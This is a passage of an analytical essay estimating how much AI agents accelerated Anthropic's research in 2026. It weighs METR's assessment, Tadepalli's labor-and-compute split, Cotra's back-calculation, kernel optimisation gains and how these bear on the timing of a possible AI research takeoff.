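The uncertainty is larger than the confidence interval suggests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the interval covers only errors in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models and method. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also made fairly slow progress before late 2025, which may make the later acceleration look bigger than it was.

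METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but called this a subjective judgment. It thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

That still leaves the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a laboratory whose researchers become more productive should buy them more compute to test their ideas. It models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labor and the company increases research compute by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Taking 55% of METR's 80% would attribute 44% of the acceleration to AI.

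Tadepalli is right that the two inputs belong together, but 44% probably understates AI's influence. On this account, Anthropic added the compute because AI had made its researchers faster, so AI was the original cause. The calculation also assumes Anthropic could expand research compute as fast as it wanted. If chips were scarce, it would have added less, and AI's share would be higher.

Neither account treats kernel work separately. Bot Mutiny notes that METR's report gives no figures for individual stages of model training. Faster kernels would also be hard to place in Tadepalli's split, because they act like extra research compute even though AI wrote them.

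The same formula gives a rough idea of their size. If agents had raised the attained efficiency of Anthropic's research chips from 40% to 60% during the year, software progress would have been about 20% faster, which is useful but far short of a doubling. Assuming a gain that large in one year is generous for a company whose engineers had already tuned its software. Whitfill and Wu mention an earlier example in which Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

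Readers can't check METR's main conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Those details would be among the best evidence on whether scarce compute will slow a takeoff. Without them, the public has to trust METR's conclusion that no bottleneck is in sight for the next year.

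The public evidence gives one weak clue. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate. Because model capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast for capabilities to advance about twice as fast. If labor and experiments matter about equally, as Cotra assumes, AI would have to speed up researchers' work four- to ninefold, and perhaps tenfold by now, since ideas have become harder to find.

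In a poll on Anthropic's internal chat, employees said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them 12 times as fast. With 12 times the labor and no extra compute, the model behind the first table predicts about 5 times the research effort if labor can easily replace compute, 3.5 times if it partly can, and no gain if it can't. Cotra's figure of two to three times falls between the last two, which suggests that compute limits research somewhat. But staff voted with emoji reactions, and people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. If the real speedup was smaller, compute may be less of a constraint than this comparison implies.

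### Much of the gain may come before a takeoff

Agents can learn to write kernels sooner than they can take over AI research, because a machine can check a kernel's output and measure its running time within minutes. A research idea may take weeks of training runs to evaluate. According to 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese summary of a June report from Anthropic, Claude's speedup on a fixed test of making code faster rose from about 3-fold to 52-fold within a year, but people still chose the research problems and judged whether to trust the results. Epoch AI's invention test, in which models fell well short of a training method devised by humans, also suggests that agents are further ahead in kernel work than in research.

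If so, labs will have already achieved much of the possible gain on their installed chips by the time AI takes over research. Raising attained efficiency from 40% to 70% before then, for example, would let their chips do 1.75 times as much work, which equals about seven months of ordinary growth in computing power. Better kernels could then add at most another factor of 1.43 during the takeoff, instead of 2.5.

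The early gain could still bring the takeoff forward. If compute alone determined when a takeoff began, getting 1.75 times as much work from each chip would make it start about seven months sooner. The shift would be smaller if laboratories also needed better ideas or data. Once the takeoff had begun, the hardware would have less unused speed left, so any sudden jump from this source would be smaller.

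This argument fails if the takeoff has already begun. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra writes that simply extrapolating the acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. In that case, agents would speed up kernels and research at the same time, and the two gains would reinforce each other.

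Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a more cautious view in June. It reports that Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but says that AI could not yet build its own successor. METR similarly found in the autumn that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that this might come soon. So kernel automation seems to be ahead of research automation, but perhaps by only a year or two.

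Agents would also have new kernels to write throughout a takeoff. When researchers try a new kind of model, there is often no fast code for its unusual operations. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Suppose a new form of attention first runs at 15% of the chip's limit, and an agent raises that to 45% in an afternoon. The lab could then test three times as many versions on the same chips. Without such agents, a faster flow of new designs would lower the fleet's average efficiency, because more of the work would run on untuned code.
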